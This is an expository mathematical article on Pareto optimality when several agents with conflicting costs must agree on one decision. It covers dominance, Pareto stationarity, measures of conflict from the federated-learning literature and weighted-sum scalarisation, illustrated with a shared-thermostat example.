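# Pareto-optimal solutions when several agents with conflicting costs must agree on one decision

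## Several agents, one shared decision, and what Pareto optimality means

A decision that affects several parties with conflicting interests is Pareto optimal when no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. The concept is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist who used it in his studies of economic efficiency and income distribution. Economists apply it to the allocation of goods across a society, and engineers apply it to designs in which improving one quality worsens another. It also applies to a narrower problem, in which a group of agents (people, firms, sensors, robots, computer programs) must all adopt the same decision though each prefers a different one.

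"Optimal" was Pareto's own word, but it is somewhat misleading because many decisions are usually Pareto optimal, and some of them look quite unfair. "Efficient", the other common word for the same property, is more modest.

### The problem

Chen and Sayed (2012), in *Distributed Pareto Optimization via Diffusion Strategies*, state the problem for a network of N agents that must all agree on one decision vector w. This vector is a list of numbers, such as the temperature of a room or the coordinates of a building site. Each agent k has a cost function J_k, which assigns each w a number J_k(w) that the agent wants to make small. The agents must choose w from a feasible set, which contains the decisions that circumstances allow. Agent k can exchange information only with its neighbours, who may be a small part of the network.

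The costs can also stay private. In the version of the problem in *Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization for Pareto Optimal Problem over Unbalanced Networks*, by Masubuchi, Wada and colleagues, agents send one another their current proposals for the decision but never disclose their cost functions. So no central office or single agent has all N cost functions from which to work out a compromise.

If one decision were best for every agent, the group would know what to look for. According to *A Multi-Objective Optimization framework for Decentralized Learning with coordination constraints* (2025), existing methods for decentralised learning, in which many machines fit a model together without a central coordinator, often assume a common objective, but in practice the machines' objectives may compete. When they do, "the best decision" has no obvious meaning, and Pareto optimality is the usual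 substitute.

A minimiser of a cost function is a decision that makes the cost as low as possible, and an agent's ideal point is a minimiser of that agent's own cost. The gradient of J_k at w is the list of its slopes, one for each number in w. It points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the cost. A point is Pareto stationary, a local condition related to Pareto optimality, when no small step helps every agent. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, as in a bowl. It is strictly convex when the line stays strictly above the graph between its ends, and strongly convex when the graph curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed quadratic.

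A smooth, strongly convex function on the whole space has exactly one minimiser, but a function that is only strictly convex may have none. *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems* (Hamada, Hayano and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the exponential function. It keeps falling towards zero, without reaching it, as its argument goes to minus infinity, so an agent with that cost has no ideal point.

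"Ideal point" has two meanings in the literature. The use above follows voting theory, where each voter has a favourite position in a space of policies and prefers alternatives closer to it, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains. In multiobjective optimisation, the term often means the list of the lowest costs that the agents could reach separately. This list is a point in the space of costs, and usually no decision attains it.

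### Three agents and a thermostat

Three agents share a room with one thermostat. Agent 1 would like 18 degrees, agent 2 would like 20, and agent 3 would like 25. Each agent's cost is the square of the gap between the actual temperature and its ideal point:

J_1(w) = (w − 18)², J_2(w) = (w − 20)², J_3(w) = (w − 25)².

| Temperature | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Cost to agent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
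| 17 | 1 | 9 | 64 | 74 |
| 18 | 0 | 4 | 49 | 53 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 29 |
| 21 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 26 |
| 25 | 49 | 25 | 0 | 74 |
| 26 | 64 | 36 | 1 | 101 |

All three agents have lower costs at 18 degrees than at 17, so none of them has a reason to choose 17. We say that 18 dominates 17. It also dominates every other temperature below 18, because all three agents would rather have it warmer. Similarly, 25 dominates every temperature above it.

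This reasoning does not hold for settings between 18 and 25. Lowering such a setting moves it further from agent 3's ideal point and increases agent 3's cost, while raising it does the same to agent 1. Every change hurts at least one agent, so no other setting dominates the original. The Pareto set is the whole interval from 18 to 25, including both ends.

Removing agent 2 would not change the interval. Majority support is also not enough for one decision to dominate another. Moving from 18 to 20 lowers agent 2's cost from 4 to 0 and agent 3's from 49 to 25, while raising agent 1's from 0 to 4. Two of the three agents would vote for the move, and the sum of the costs drops from 53 to 29, but 20 does not dominate 18 because agent 1 is worse off.

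### The definitions

A feasible decision x dominates another feasible decision y when J_k(x) ≤ J_k(y) for every agent k and J_j(x) < J_j(y) for at least one agent j. A feasible decision is Pareto optimal when no feasible decision dominates it. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition that is sometimes easier to use: x is Pareto optimal if every feasible y that gives no agent a higher cost than x gives every agent the same cost as x.

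The Pareto set contains all the Pareto-optimal decisions. The Pareto front contains the lists of costs (J_1(w), …, J_N(w)) that those decisions produce. In the thermostat example, the Pareto set is the range of temperatures from 18 to 25 degrees, and the Pareto front is a curve in a three-dimensional space of costs, running from (0, 4, 49) to (49, 25, 0). With agents 1 and 3 alone, the front is the curve √J_1 + √J_3 = 7, from (0, 49) to (49, 0), because at any setting between 18 and 25 their distances from their ideal points add up to 7 degrees. In Chen and Sayed's general picture for two agents, the achievable pairs of costs fill a region, and the front is the part of its edge where lowering one cost without raising the other would mean leaving the region.

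Whether a decision is Pareto-optimal depends on which decisions are feasible. If the thermostat goes no higher than 22, the Pareto set shrinks to the interval from 18 to 22. If it goes no higher than 17, then 17 becomes the only Pareto-optimal setting, because the settings that dominated it are no longer available. In general, restricting the feasible set can add decisions to the Pareto set, but it never removes one that is still feasible, because removing alternatives cannot create a new one that dominates it.

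Theorems often use a weaker property. A feasible decision is weakly Pareto optimal when no feasible decision lowers every agent's cost. Ordinary (or "strong") Pareto optimality implies weak Pareto optimality, but the converse can fail. For example, suppose one agent has the cost (w − 20)² and a second agent has cost 0 anywhere between 19 and 24 degrees. At 22 the costs are 4 and 0. No setting can lower the second agent's cost below 0, so 22 is weakly Pareto optimal. But at 20 both costs are 0, so 20 dominates 22, and 22 is not Pareto optimal.

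Pareto optimality and weak Pareto optimality differ here because the second agent's cost has a flat stretch. Auger and colleagues cite the result that the two notions coincide when all costs are continuous and strictly convex. The proof is short if the feasible set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose y dominates x. At least one agent's cost differs between them, so x and y are different decisions, and the halfway point between them is feasible. By strict convexity, each agent's cost there is strictly below the average of its costs at x and y, which is at most its cost at x. The halfway point is therefore strictly better than x for every agent, so x was not even weakly Pareto optimal. The two notions coincide in the thermostat example because its costs are squared distances, which are strictly convex.

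Pareto-optimal decisions do not always exist. A single agent with the exponential cost above has none, because a lower cost is always available. At least one exists when the costs are continuous and the feasible set is closed and bounded. Under these conditions, every decision outside the Pareto set is also dominated by some decision in it, so the group can always move to a Pareto-optimal decision without making any agent worse off. Any real thermostat meets these conditions, since it has a lowest and a highest setting.

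### The shape of the Pareto set

The interval from 18 to 25 is a special case of a more general result. When each agent's cost is the squared Euclidean (straight-line) distance to its ideal point, and every decision is feasible, the Pareto set is the convex hull of the ideal points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. For two agents, this is the segment between their ideal points, and for three agents in a plane, it is a filled triangle, provided their ideal points are not all on one line. Hamada and colleagues credit the result to Harold Kuhn's 1967 work on placing a facility near several demand points.

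One half of the proof shows that for every point outside the hull, some point in the hull is better for every agent. Chepoi and Nouioua, in *Pareto envelopes in R3 under l1 and l∞ distance functions*, use the point of the hull closest to the outside point. Suppose three colleagues with desks at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) are placing a printer, and somebody proposes (3, 3). The squared distances from the desks are 18, 10 and 10. At (2, 2), the closest point of the triangle, they are all 8. The same happens for any point outside the hull. At the closest point, the directions to the outside point and to any other point of the hull form at least a right angle so, by Pythagoras, moving to the closest point brings every agent strictly nearer to its ideal point.

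For the other half, take a point p in the hull and any other point w. Since p is a weighted average of the ideal points, the ideal points cannot all lie ahead of an observer who stands at p and faces w. At least one agent's ideal point lies behind the observer or exactly to the side, and that agent is further from its ideal point at w than at p. So w does not dominate p. In the thermostat example, "ahead" and "behind" are warmer and cooler, and this is the same argument we gave there.

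The Pareto set depends on how the agents measure distance. Under the city-block distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical gaps, the Pareto set for two agents at (0, 0) and (4, 4) is the whole square between them, including its corners. The corner (4, 0) and the midpoint (2, 2) are both at distance 4 from each agent. The two agents' distances from any point add up to at least 8, so a decision closer than 4 to one agent must be farther than 4 from the other.

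The Pareto set also depends on how much each agent cares about each part of the decision. Suppose two agents set two dials, x and y. Agent 1 wants both at 0 and minds errors on the second dial four times as much, with cost x² + 4y². Agent 2 wants both at 1 and minds errors on the first dial four times as much, with cost 4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)². If they meet halfway on both dials, each bears a cost of 1.25. This compromise is dominated by setting the dials to 0.8 and 0.2, where each agent gives way on the dial it cares less about and bears a cost of 0.8. For quadratic costs like these, Auger and colleagues derive a formula for the entire Pareto set. With two agents, the set is generally a bent curve between their ideal points, but it is a straight segment when the ratio of the two costs' curvatures is the same in every direction.

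### Consensus, Nash equilibrium and lowest total cost

Agents can agree on a decision that is not Pareto optimal. Agreement and Pareto optimality are easy to confuse, particularly in work on networks, where getting the agents to agree is already difficult. Masubuchi and colleagues treat them as separate requirements. Each agent holds its own copy of the decision, consensus requires all the copies to be equal, and Pareto optimality is a further requirement on the shared value. Suppose the agents in the room begin with guesses of 12, 15 and 18 degrees and repeatedly average them with equal weights. They settle on 15, where their costs are 9, 25 and 100. All three would do better at 18 degrees, where their costs would be 0, 4 and 49. The averaging did not use the cost functions, so there was no reason to expect a better outcome.

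A Nash equilibrium applies to a different kind of problem, in which each agent controls its own variable. It is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two robbers sit in separate cells and each may confess or stay silent. Suppose each serves one year if both stay silent and three years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Confessing shortens a robber's own sentence whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would serve less time if both stayed silent. The equilibrium is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal, since a change from any of the other three lengthens somebody's sentence.

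Allowing random choices enlarges the set of feasible decisions, which can change which ones are Pareto optimal. Suppose the two prisoners instead get 1 year each if both stay silent and 1.2 years each if both confess, while if only one confesses, that prisoner gets 0 years and the other gets 1.5. Confessing is still the better choice for each. But if each prisoner tosses a fair coin to decide whether to confess, each expects (1 + 1.2 + 0 + 1.5)/4 = 0.925 years, less than the 1 year from joint silence. Joint silence is therefore no longer Pareto optimal when random choices are allowed and the costs are expected sentences.

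Agents who share a thermostat have no temperature of their own to change, so the question behind Nash equilibrium, whether any agent would gain by deviating alone, does not arise in this form. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) makes the same distinction, using Nash equilibrium for agents who might deviate on their own and Pareto optimality for agents who coordinate on a joint action.

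A decision that minimises the total cost is always Pareto optimal, since any decision that dominated it would have a smaller total, but it is only one of many Pareto-optimal decisions. In the thermostat example, the total of the three costs is smallest at 21 degrees, the average of the ideal points, where it is 26. Comparing totals does not show which other settings are Pareto optimal. The total is lower at 17.5 degrees (62.75) than at 25 degrees (74), but 25 is Pareto optimal and 17.5 is not, because 18 dominates it.

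### What the definition leaves open

Choosing 25 degrees is Pareto optimal because any other temperature would raise agent 3's cost, and a change that raises even one agent's cost is not a Pareto improvement. This may be surprising, since agent 3 gets exactly what it wants while the others bear costs of 49 and 25. For the same reason, any agent's unique ideal point is Pareto optimal if the group can adopt it, however extreme it is. Even a dictator with a unique favourite always produces a Pareto-optimal decision, so Pareto optimality is not evidence that anyone has considered the others' costs.

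Pareto optimality does not rank the settings within the Pareto set. Neither 21 nor 25 dominates the other, and the same is true of any two Pareto-optimal settings with different costs. A Pareto-optimal setting also need not be better for everyone than a dominated one. Agents 1 and 2 both prefer 17 degrees to 25, even though 17 is dominated and 25 is Pareto optimal. The only Pareto-optimal settings that dominate 17 are those from 18 to 19, because anything warmer raises agent 1's cost above its cost of 1 at 17. To choose a single setting, a group needs something more, such as weights on the agents' costs or a rule for bargaining.

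Part of the explanation is that dominance compares each agent's cost at one decision only with the same agent's cost at another, never with another agent's cost. Auger and colleagues show that replacing any agent's cost J_k with φ(J_k), where φ is strictly increasing, leaves the Pareto set unchanged. This holds because φ preserves every comparison J_k(x) ≤ J_k(y), and every strict comparison, so the same decisions dominate one another before and after. This is why Kuhn's result holds for plain distances as well as squared ones.

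The Pareto set does not change when an agent multiplies its cost by a positive constant, which is convenient when the agents have no common unit of cost. If agent 3 multiplies its cost by ten, the Pareto set is still the interval from 18 to 25 degrees, but the minimiser of the sum moves from 21 to 24 degrees. We cannot tell from the Pareto set whether agent 3 really suffers ten times as much or merely counts in smaller units.

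The rescaling must be strictly increasing. If agent 3 stops caring about gaps of up to three degrees, so that all squared distances up to 9 become zero, its cost is flat from 22 to 28, and the Pareto set shrinks to the interval from 18 to 22. Even when the Pareto set is unchanged, it may be harder to find. Taking the fourth root of a squared distance preserves the minimiser and the ordering of decisions but turns the smooth bowl into a sharp, non-convex dip, so an algorithm that relies on gradients or convexity can behave quite differently.

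## Agents with a common best solution and agents without one

If all three agents in the room liked 21 degrees best, they would have no conflict to resolve, even if one of them minded the cold ten times as much as the others. A decision that minimises every agent's cost at once is called a common minimiser. Some early work on networks of cooperating agents assumed that one existed, which makes the problem much easier.

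### A single point or a curve

Chen and Sayed plot the region of achievable costs for two agents in both cases, with agent 1's cost on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical axis. If the agents have a common minimiser, the region's leftmost point is also its lowest, and that point is the whole Pareto front. If they don't, the leftmost and lowest points are different, and the front is the part of the region's edge between them.

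If the agents have a common minimiser, the Pareto front is a single point. A common minimiser gives every agent its lowest cost, so it dominates any decision at which some agent's cost is higher. The Pareto-optimal decisions are therefore the common minimisers, which all produce the same costs. The same decisions minimise the weighted sum π_1 J_1(w) + … + π_N J_N(w) for any positive weights π_k, because the sum is smallest only when every agent's cost is at its lowest. If the costs are smooth and a common minimiser is not on the boundary of the feasible set, every agent's gradient is zero there.

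Agents 1 and 3, with ideal points of 18 and 25 degrees, have no common best decision. At 21 degrees their gradients are 6 and −8, which cancel only in a weighted average, with weights 4/7 and 3/7. The sum of the two costs with those weights is therefore smallest at 21 degrees. Varying the weights gives every temperature from 18 to 25 degrees.

For smooth, strongly convex costs, Hamada and colleagues show that the minimiser of the weighted sum moves continuously as the weights change and passes through every Pareto-optimal decision. With two agents and no common minimiser, the front is therefore a curve. With three agents it is typically a curved triangle, but it can have fewer dimensions. In the thermostat example it is only a curve, because the decision is a single number and different weights can lead to the same setting. For example, 20 degrees minimises both agent 2's cost alone and the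 weighted sum with 5/7 on agent 1 and 2/7 on agent 3. If the agents must choose from a short list of options, the front is a few separate points.

Common minimisers are rare unless the problem's structure guarantees them. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* gives two examples of such structure: the agents may all have the same objective, or their objectives may all be monotone functions of the same number. The second works only if the objectives are all increasing or all decreasing. When a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, both have monotone objectives, but the buyer's cost rises with the price while the seller's falls, so they have no common minimiser.

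### Pareto stationarity

A decision w is Pareto stationary when there are non-negative weights λ_1, …, λ_N, adding up to 1, for which

λ_1 ∇J_1(w) + … + λ_N ∇J_N(w) = 0,

where ∇J_k(w) is agent k's gradient. If all the gradients are zero, any weights will do. Otherwise only particular weights work, if any do.

The gradients in the thermostat example are 2(w − 18), 2(w − 20) and 2(w − 25). At 17 degrees they are −2, −6 and −16, and no weighted average of three negative numbers is zero. At 21 they are 6, 2 and −8, which average to zero with equal weights. At 18 they are 0, −4 and −14, and putting all the weight on agent 1 gives zero. The stationary settings are exactly those from 18 to 25, which in this example is also the Pareto set.

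The definition rules out any direction in which every agent's cost initially falls at a nonzero rate. If the decision w moves in a direction d, agent k's cost initially changes at the rate ∇J_k(w)·d. When the weighted average of the gradients is zero, the same weighted average of these rates is zero, so the rates cannot all be negative.

Every Pareto-optimal decision is Pareto stationary if the costs are smooth and every decision is feasible. To prove this, we take a decision w that is not stationary and find a small step that lowers every agent's cost.

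The weighted averages of the gradients at w form a closed, bounded, convex set, which does not contain zero because w is not stationary. The set therefore has a nonzero shortest vector, g. For each agent k, the set contains the segment from g to ∇J_k(w), so no vector on that segment is shorter than g. It follows that g·∇J_k(w) is at least |g|², because otherwise the vectors on the segment close to g would be shorter than g. A step of size s in the direction −g therefore changes agent k's cost by at most −s|g|², plus an error that shrinks faster than s. When s is small enough, every agent's cost falls, so w is not even weakly Pareto optimal.

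The proof assumes that the step is possible. If the thermostat cannot go above 17 degrees, 17 is Pareto optimal but not stationary, because the limit prevents a step that would benefit all three agents. For problems with such limits, the condition needs extra terms for the constraints.

### When a stationary decision is Pareto optimal

The converse depends on whether the costs are convex. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, restate a 1980 result that a Pareto stationary decision is weakly Pareto optimal if every cost is convex, and Pareto optimal if every cost is strictly convex.

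The proof uses the fact that a smooth convex function never lies below its tangents, so J_k(y) ≥ J_k(w) + ∇J_k(w)·(y − w) for any other decision y. When each agent's inequality is multiplied by λ_k and the results are added, the gradient terms cancel. The weighted sum of costs is therefore at least as high at y as at w, so y cannot lower every agent's cost. If the costs are strictly convex, w is also Pareto optimal, since the two notions then coincide, as the previous section showed.

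Convexity alone does not guarantee full Pareto optimality, because some weights may be zero. At 22 degrees, the previous section's example of a setting that is only weakly Pareto optimal, the gradients are 4 and 0. All the weight goes on the second agent, whose cost is flat there, so 22 is stationary even though 20 dominates it. This cannot happen if all the weights are positive, because a decision that dominated w would have a lower weighted sum of costs.

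If the costs are not convex, a Pareto stationary decision can be bad for every agent. Suppose two agents both dislike 20 degrees and would be happy with either 18 or 22, and each has the cost ((w − 20)² − 4)². At 20 degrees both gradients are zero, so 20 is Pareto stationary, but each agent's cost is 16. Moving one degree either way reduces both costs to 9, and moving two degrees reduces them to 0. The gradients at 20 don't reveal these improvements because the costs are flat there. In other cases a stationary decision is a local minimum, and only a large move reduces the costs.

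Papers sometimes confuse Pareto stationarity with Pareto optimality. *SANet* (2025), a design for AI agents that manage a 6G mobile network, describes a Pareto stationary solution as one where no agent's objective can improve unless another's deteriorates. That is the definition of Pareto optimality, which is equivalent to Pareto stationarity when costs are strictly convex, but not in general.

Zero gradients don't guarantee a common minimiser either. *FedPD* (2020) uses the pair of costs ½w² and −½w². Both gradients are zero at w = 0, but agent 1's cost is at its lowest there and agent 2's is at its highest. Every w is Pareto optimal for this pair, since moving towards zero raises agent 2's cost and moving away from it raises agent 1's.

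### Measuring the conflict

In federated learning, many devices fit a shared model without pooling their data. Disagreement between the devices' costs can slow the algorithms down, so researchers want to measure it. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), some analyses limit how far each device's gradient differs from the overall gradient, and others limit the difference between the devices' optimum values and the overall one.

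The measure in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) is the lowest average cost minus the average of the agents' individual lowest costs. In the thermostat example, the average cost is lowest at 21 degrees, where it is (9 + 1 + 16)/3 = 26/3. Each agent could reach a cost of 0 alone, so the measure is 26/3, or about 8.7, which is the average increase in cost from sharing one thermostat.

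Kluger, Attia and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks*, use gradients instead. They take the decision that minimises the average cost and average the squared differences between each agent's gradient and the average gradient there. The average gradient is zero at that decision, so the result is the mean squared gradient. At 21 degrees it is (6² + 2² + 8²)/3 = 104/3, or about 34.7.

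Both numbers are zero when the agents have a common minimiser at which their gradients are zero. Conversely, if the costs are convex, the average cost has a minimiser, and either number is zero, then that minimiser is best for every agent. This can fail without convexity. If agent 1 has cost ½w² and agent 2 has cost −½w², the mean squared gradient is zero at w = 0, but agent 2 has no minimiser.

In the thermostat example, the mean squared gradient is four times the gap because each agent's squared gradient, 4(w − a)² for an ideal point a, is four times its cost. More generally, if the curvature of every cost lies between two positive numbers μ and L, the mean squared gradient is between 2μ and 2L times the gap. In the example, μ and L are both 2.

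Unlike the Pareto set, both numbers depend on the agents' units of cost. If agent 3 multiplies its cost by ten, the gap rises from 26/3 to 62/3.

Kluger and colleagues distinguish their condition from a stronger one, common in earlier work, which limits the differences between gradients at every decision, not only at the best one. For example, two agents with costs w² and 3w² agree that 0 is best, so both measures of conflict are zero. But their gradients are 2w and 6w, and the difference grows without limit as w does, so the stronger condition fails.

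Conflict between agents can slow optimisation substantially. Kluger and colleagues compare how many machines different methods can use before adding more stops helping. For a standard method, decentralised stochastic gradient descent, this number is proportional to √ρ when the conflict is close to zero and to ρ otherwise, given the same amount of data. The value of ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is small when information spreads slowly through the network. With ρ = 0.01, conflict reduces the number of useful machines by a factor of about ten. The error bound for their own method depends only logarithmically on the conflict measure.

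### Agents with several best decisions

Suppose agent 1 is equally comfortable anywhere from 18 to 22 degrees, agent 2 from 20 to 25, and agent 3 from 21 to 24. The settings from 21 to 22 suit all three agents and make up the whole Pareto set. A common minimiser exists whenever the agents' sets of minimisers share at least one decision, even if the sets are not equal.

*What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025), which studies machines that fit a model together, defines a set of minimisers for each machine and another for the average cost. When the machines' sets all share at least one point, the minimisers of the average cost are exactly the points they share. In *Reaching an Optimal Consensus*, Shi, Johansson and Hong (2011) use this fact to search for a point in every agent's set instead of minimising the total cost.

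A group of agents may have no common best solution even if every pair of them does. Suppose three agents set two dials, x and y, and their costs are x², y² and (x + y − 1)². Agents 1 and 2 both have zero cost at (0, 0), agents 1 and 3 at (0, 1), and agents 2 and 3 at (1, 0). But no setting gives all three zero cost, since x and y cannot both be 0 and add up to 1. The total cost is lowest at (1/3, 1/3), where each agent's cost is 1/9.

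In sensing problems, the agents' sets of best solutions often overlap at a single point. Imagine one sensor that measures only an object's east–west position and another that measures only its north–south position. The first sensor's cost is lowest all along the north–south line through the object, and the second's is lowest all along the east–west line through it. Neither sensor can locate the object alone, but together they can. Chen and Sayed (2013), in *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks*, treat the general case, in which each agent observes noisy linear combinations of the same unknown numbers. The group can identify all the numbers as long as any change in them would affect at least one agent's measurements, even if each agent's measurements are unaffected by some changes.

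### Apparent conflict from noisy data

Now suppose that 18, 20 and 25 are readings from three thermometers in one room, and the agents want to estimate the temperature rather than set it. If each agent's cost is the squared distance from its own reading, the cost functions are the same as before, so the Pareto set still runs from 18 to 25 and the gap is still 26/3. But all three agents want the true temperature, even if it differs from their own readings.

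The agents conflict because each one's cost is based on a single noisy reading instead of the expected cost it cares about. If the noise averages to zero, the expected squared distance from a fresh reading is (w − t)² plus the variance of the noise, where t is the true temperature. All three agents' expected costs are therefore lowest at w = t. Each agent's cost there equals the variance of its noise, and the gap is zero because it subtracts each agent's own minimum.

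More data therefore brings the agents' best solutions closer together. Suppose the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and each agent's cost is the average squared distance between the decision and its own n readings. The expected gap between the three agents is then 6/n, which is 6 for one reading each and 0.06 for a hundred. If the agents actually preferred 18, 20 and 25 degrees, the gap would stay at 26/3 however much data they collected.

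*On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* describes the same contrast, with a gap that goes to zero as samples accumulate if the agents' data come from the same distribution and is nonzero otherwise. The second claim is too strong, because the gap can also be zero when the distributions differ. For example, a precise thermometer and a noisy one produce readings with different distributions, but the expected costs of both are lowest at the true temperature.

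A persistent gap shows that the costs have different minimisers, but the agents may still want the same thing. For example, if one agent's thermometer always reads three degrees too high, the gap will last until someone recalibrates it.

Agents who observe the same world can still have a real conflict. In Chen and Sayed's 2012 financial simulation, ten agents choose how much to invest in each of five assets. Three observe returns and want a high expected return. Four observe how returns fluctuate and want low variance. The other three know the budget and the tax rules. The first group would invest the whole budget, while the second would invest as little as the rules allow. Both groups would learn more about the market from more observations, but they would still have no common minimiser.

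### Different ideal points, same next step

Agents who disagree about the best decision may still agree about what to do next. If the room is at 15 degrees, the three agents' cost gradients are −6, −10 and −20, so everyone gains from turning the heating up until the room reaches 18 degrees. At that point they start to disagree about whether to heat it further.

When the decision involves more than one number, it is harder to see that everyone can gain. In the printer example, with the printer at (3, 3), a step straight towards agent 2's desk at (4, 0) moves it away from agent 3's desk at (0, 4), and a step straight towards agent 3's desk moves it away from agent 2's. But a diagonal step towards (2, 2) helps everyone.

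The shortest weighted average g from the proof above gives such steps. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026) studies methods that repeatedly move along −g, which lowers every cost until the decision is stationary. Hu and colleagues use the length of g to measure how far a decision is from being Pareto stationary. In the thermostat example, this length is 6 at 15 degrees, 2 at 17, and 0 from 18 to 25. It does not measure conflict, because it falls to zero as the group uses up the changes that lower every cost, while the gap of 26/3 stays the same wherever the group starts.

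### Why sensing networks could assume a common minimiser

Chen and Sayed (2011), in *Diffusion Adaptation Strategies for Distributed Optimization and Learning over Networks*, assume that all the agents' costs have the same minimiser. Their examples include tracking a target, finding the source of a chemical leak, estimating a physical model, animals foraging as a group, and machines learning from data with the same underlying distribution. In each example, the right answer is the same for every agent. A chemical leak, for instance, is in one place, and every sensor's expected cost is lowest there if the sensors are unbiased.

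When agents share a best solution, an agent whose own cost has a unique minimiser could find the solution alone, given enough data, and cooperation only makes this faster or more accurate. An agent can also test a proposed answer by checking whether the gradient of its own cost is zero there. Neither is possible when the agents' ideal points differ. In the room example, the total cost is lowest at 21 degrees, but none of the three agents has a zero gradient there, and none could have worked out that temperature without information about the others.

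When all the agents in a sensing network have the same minimiser, the designer can give accurate sensors more influence without changing the solution the network should reach. Chen and Sayed's 2013 paper shows that when the agents have no common minimiser, changing the weights they use to average one another's estimates can steer the network towards a different Pareto-optimal decision. The choice of weights then favours some agents over others.

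The timing of communication matters more when agents have no common minimiser. Suppose each agent takes several gradient steps on its own cost and then the group averages the results. If the costs are convex with a common minimiser and the steps are small enough, neither the steps nor the averaging can move the estimates further from that minimiser. Without these conditions, the estimates can diverge, as *FedPD* shows with the costs ½w² and −½w². With a step size of 0.1, two steps multiply agent 1's estimate by 0.81 and agent 2's by 1.21. The average is 1.01 times the original, so the group moves 1% further from zero in every round, although the total cost is zero everywhere and all decisions are equally good.

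Agents with a common minimiser can all settle on it. Shi, Proutiere and Johansson (2012) prove in *Distributed Optimization* that agents with smooth, convex costs who follow a fixed rule generally cannot settle on a minimiser of their total cost unless they have a common minimiser. In their model, each agent updates its estimate using its own gradient and a signal from its neighbours, which is zero when the agent and its neighbours agree. Suppose all the agents have reached the same minimiser of the total cost. The signals are then zero, so the agents stay together only if their gradients are equal. The gradients sum to zero at that point, so each gradient must be zero. Because the costs are convex, the point therefore minimises every agent's cost.

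Three agents at 21 degrees, with gradients 6, 2 and −8, would therefore move apart again as soon as they agreed. Shi and colleagues show that, under mild conditions and with two-way communication, fixed rules can still bring the agents within any chosen error of the best total. The theorem does not apply to rules whose steps shrink over time, because they are not fixed. Constant steps generally leave a small error. In Chen and Sayed's 2012 analysis, part of this error comes from the agents' individual gradients at the solution, which are zero when the agents have a common minimiser.

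## Turning many costs into one: weighted sums and other scalarisations

A group that needs a single decision can combine the agents' costs into one number and minimise that number. The general name for this is scalarisation. Its most common form is the weighted sum

π_1 J_1(w) + … + π_N J_N(w),

where the weights π_k are non-negative and not all zero. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a language-model interface for problems with several objectives, credits the method to a 1963 paper by Lotfi Zadeh. However, Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, also cites a 1955 paper by Gass and Saaty.

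Multiplying every weight by the same positive number scales the sum without moving its minimiser, so only the proportions matter, and we can take the weights to add up to 1. In the thermostat example, the minimiser is the weighted average of the ideal points, 18π_1 + 20π_2 + 25π_3. Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give 20.25 degrees, compared with 21 for equal weights. In a network, the way agents average one another's estimates can set the weights without anyone choosing them, as a later section explains.

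If all the weights are positive, every minimiser of the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because any decision that dominated it would have a smaller weighted sum. The proof assumes nothing about the costs or the feasible set, so it applies to a short list of options as well as to smooth, convex costs.

If some weights are zero, the minimiser may be only weakly Pareto optimal, like 22 degrees in the earlier example of an agent with a flat cost. However, Miettinen proves that a unique minimiser is Pareto optimal even if some weights are zero, because any decision that dominated it would also minimise the weighted sum.

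### Finding weights for a given decision

If the costs and the feasible set are convex, every Pareto-optimal decision x minimises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. The previous section mentioned this for smooth, strongly convex costs, but a geometric argument also covers costs with corners and flat stretches.

Let A be the set of all lists of costs (c_1, …, c_N) that some feasible decision meets or beats for every agent. This set is convex. If decision u meets one list and decision v meets another, the decision halfway between u and v costs each agent at most the average of its costs at u and v, so it meets the average of the two lists. The same holds for any other mixture. Let B be the set of lists in which every agent's cost is strictly lower than at x. B is also convex, and it shares no list with A, because otherwise some decision would be better than x for every agent.

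A hyperplane (a line for two agents, a plane for three) can separate any two convex sets that have no point in common. So there are numbers π_1, …, π_N, not all zero, and a number b such that π_1 c_1 + … + π_N c_N is at least b on A and at most b on B. No π_k is negative, because A contains lists with arbitrarily large c_k, and a negative π_k would make the sum less than b for some of them. B contains lists arbitrarily close to the costs at x, so the weighted sum at x is at most b. Every feasible decision has its costs in A, where the sum is at least b, so x minimises the weighted sum. The hyperplane touches A at the costs of x without cutting into it, and is called a supporting hyperplane.

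The argument uses convexity only to show that A is convex, and De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state the theorem with this weaker condition. It is weaker because relabelling the decisions can make the costs non-convex without changing A. For example, if a dial reading of t sets the room to t³ degrees, agent 1's cost is (t³ − 18)², which is not convex in t. But the achievable costs are unchanged, so suitable weights still exist for every Pareto-optimal setting. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, use the same idea in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how to act. The costs they study are convex in how often the program takes each action in each situation, though not in its policy.

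Other decisions may minimise the same weighted sum as x. Suppose two agents split a bill of 10 euros. With equal weights, every split gives the same weighted sum. With any other weights, the sum is smallest when the agent with the smaller weight pays everything. Equal weights therefore allow an even split, but no weights single it out. Miettinen mentions a related difficulty in linear problems, where standard solvers usually return only corner solutions.

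### Zero weights and proper Pareto optimality

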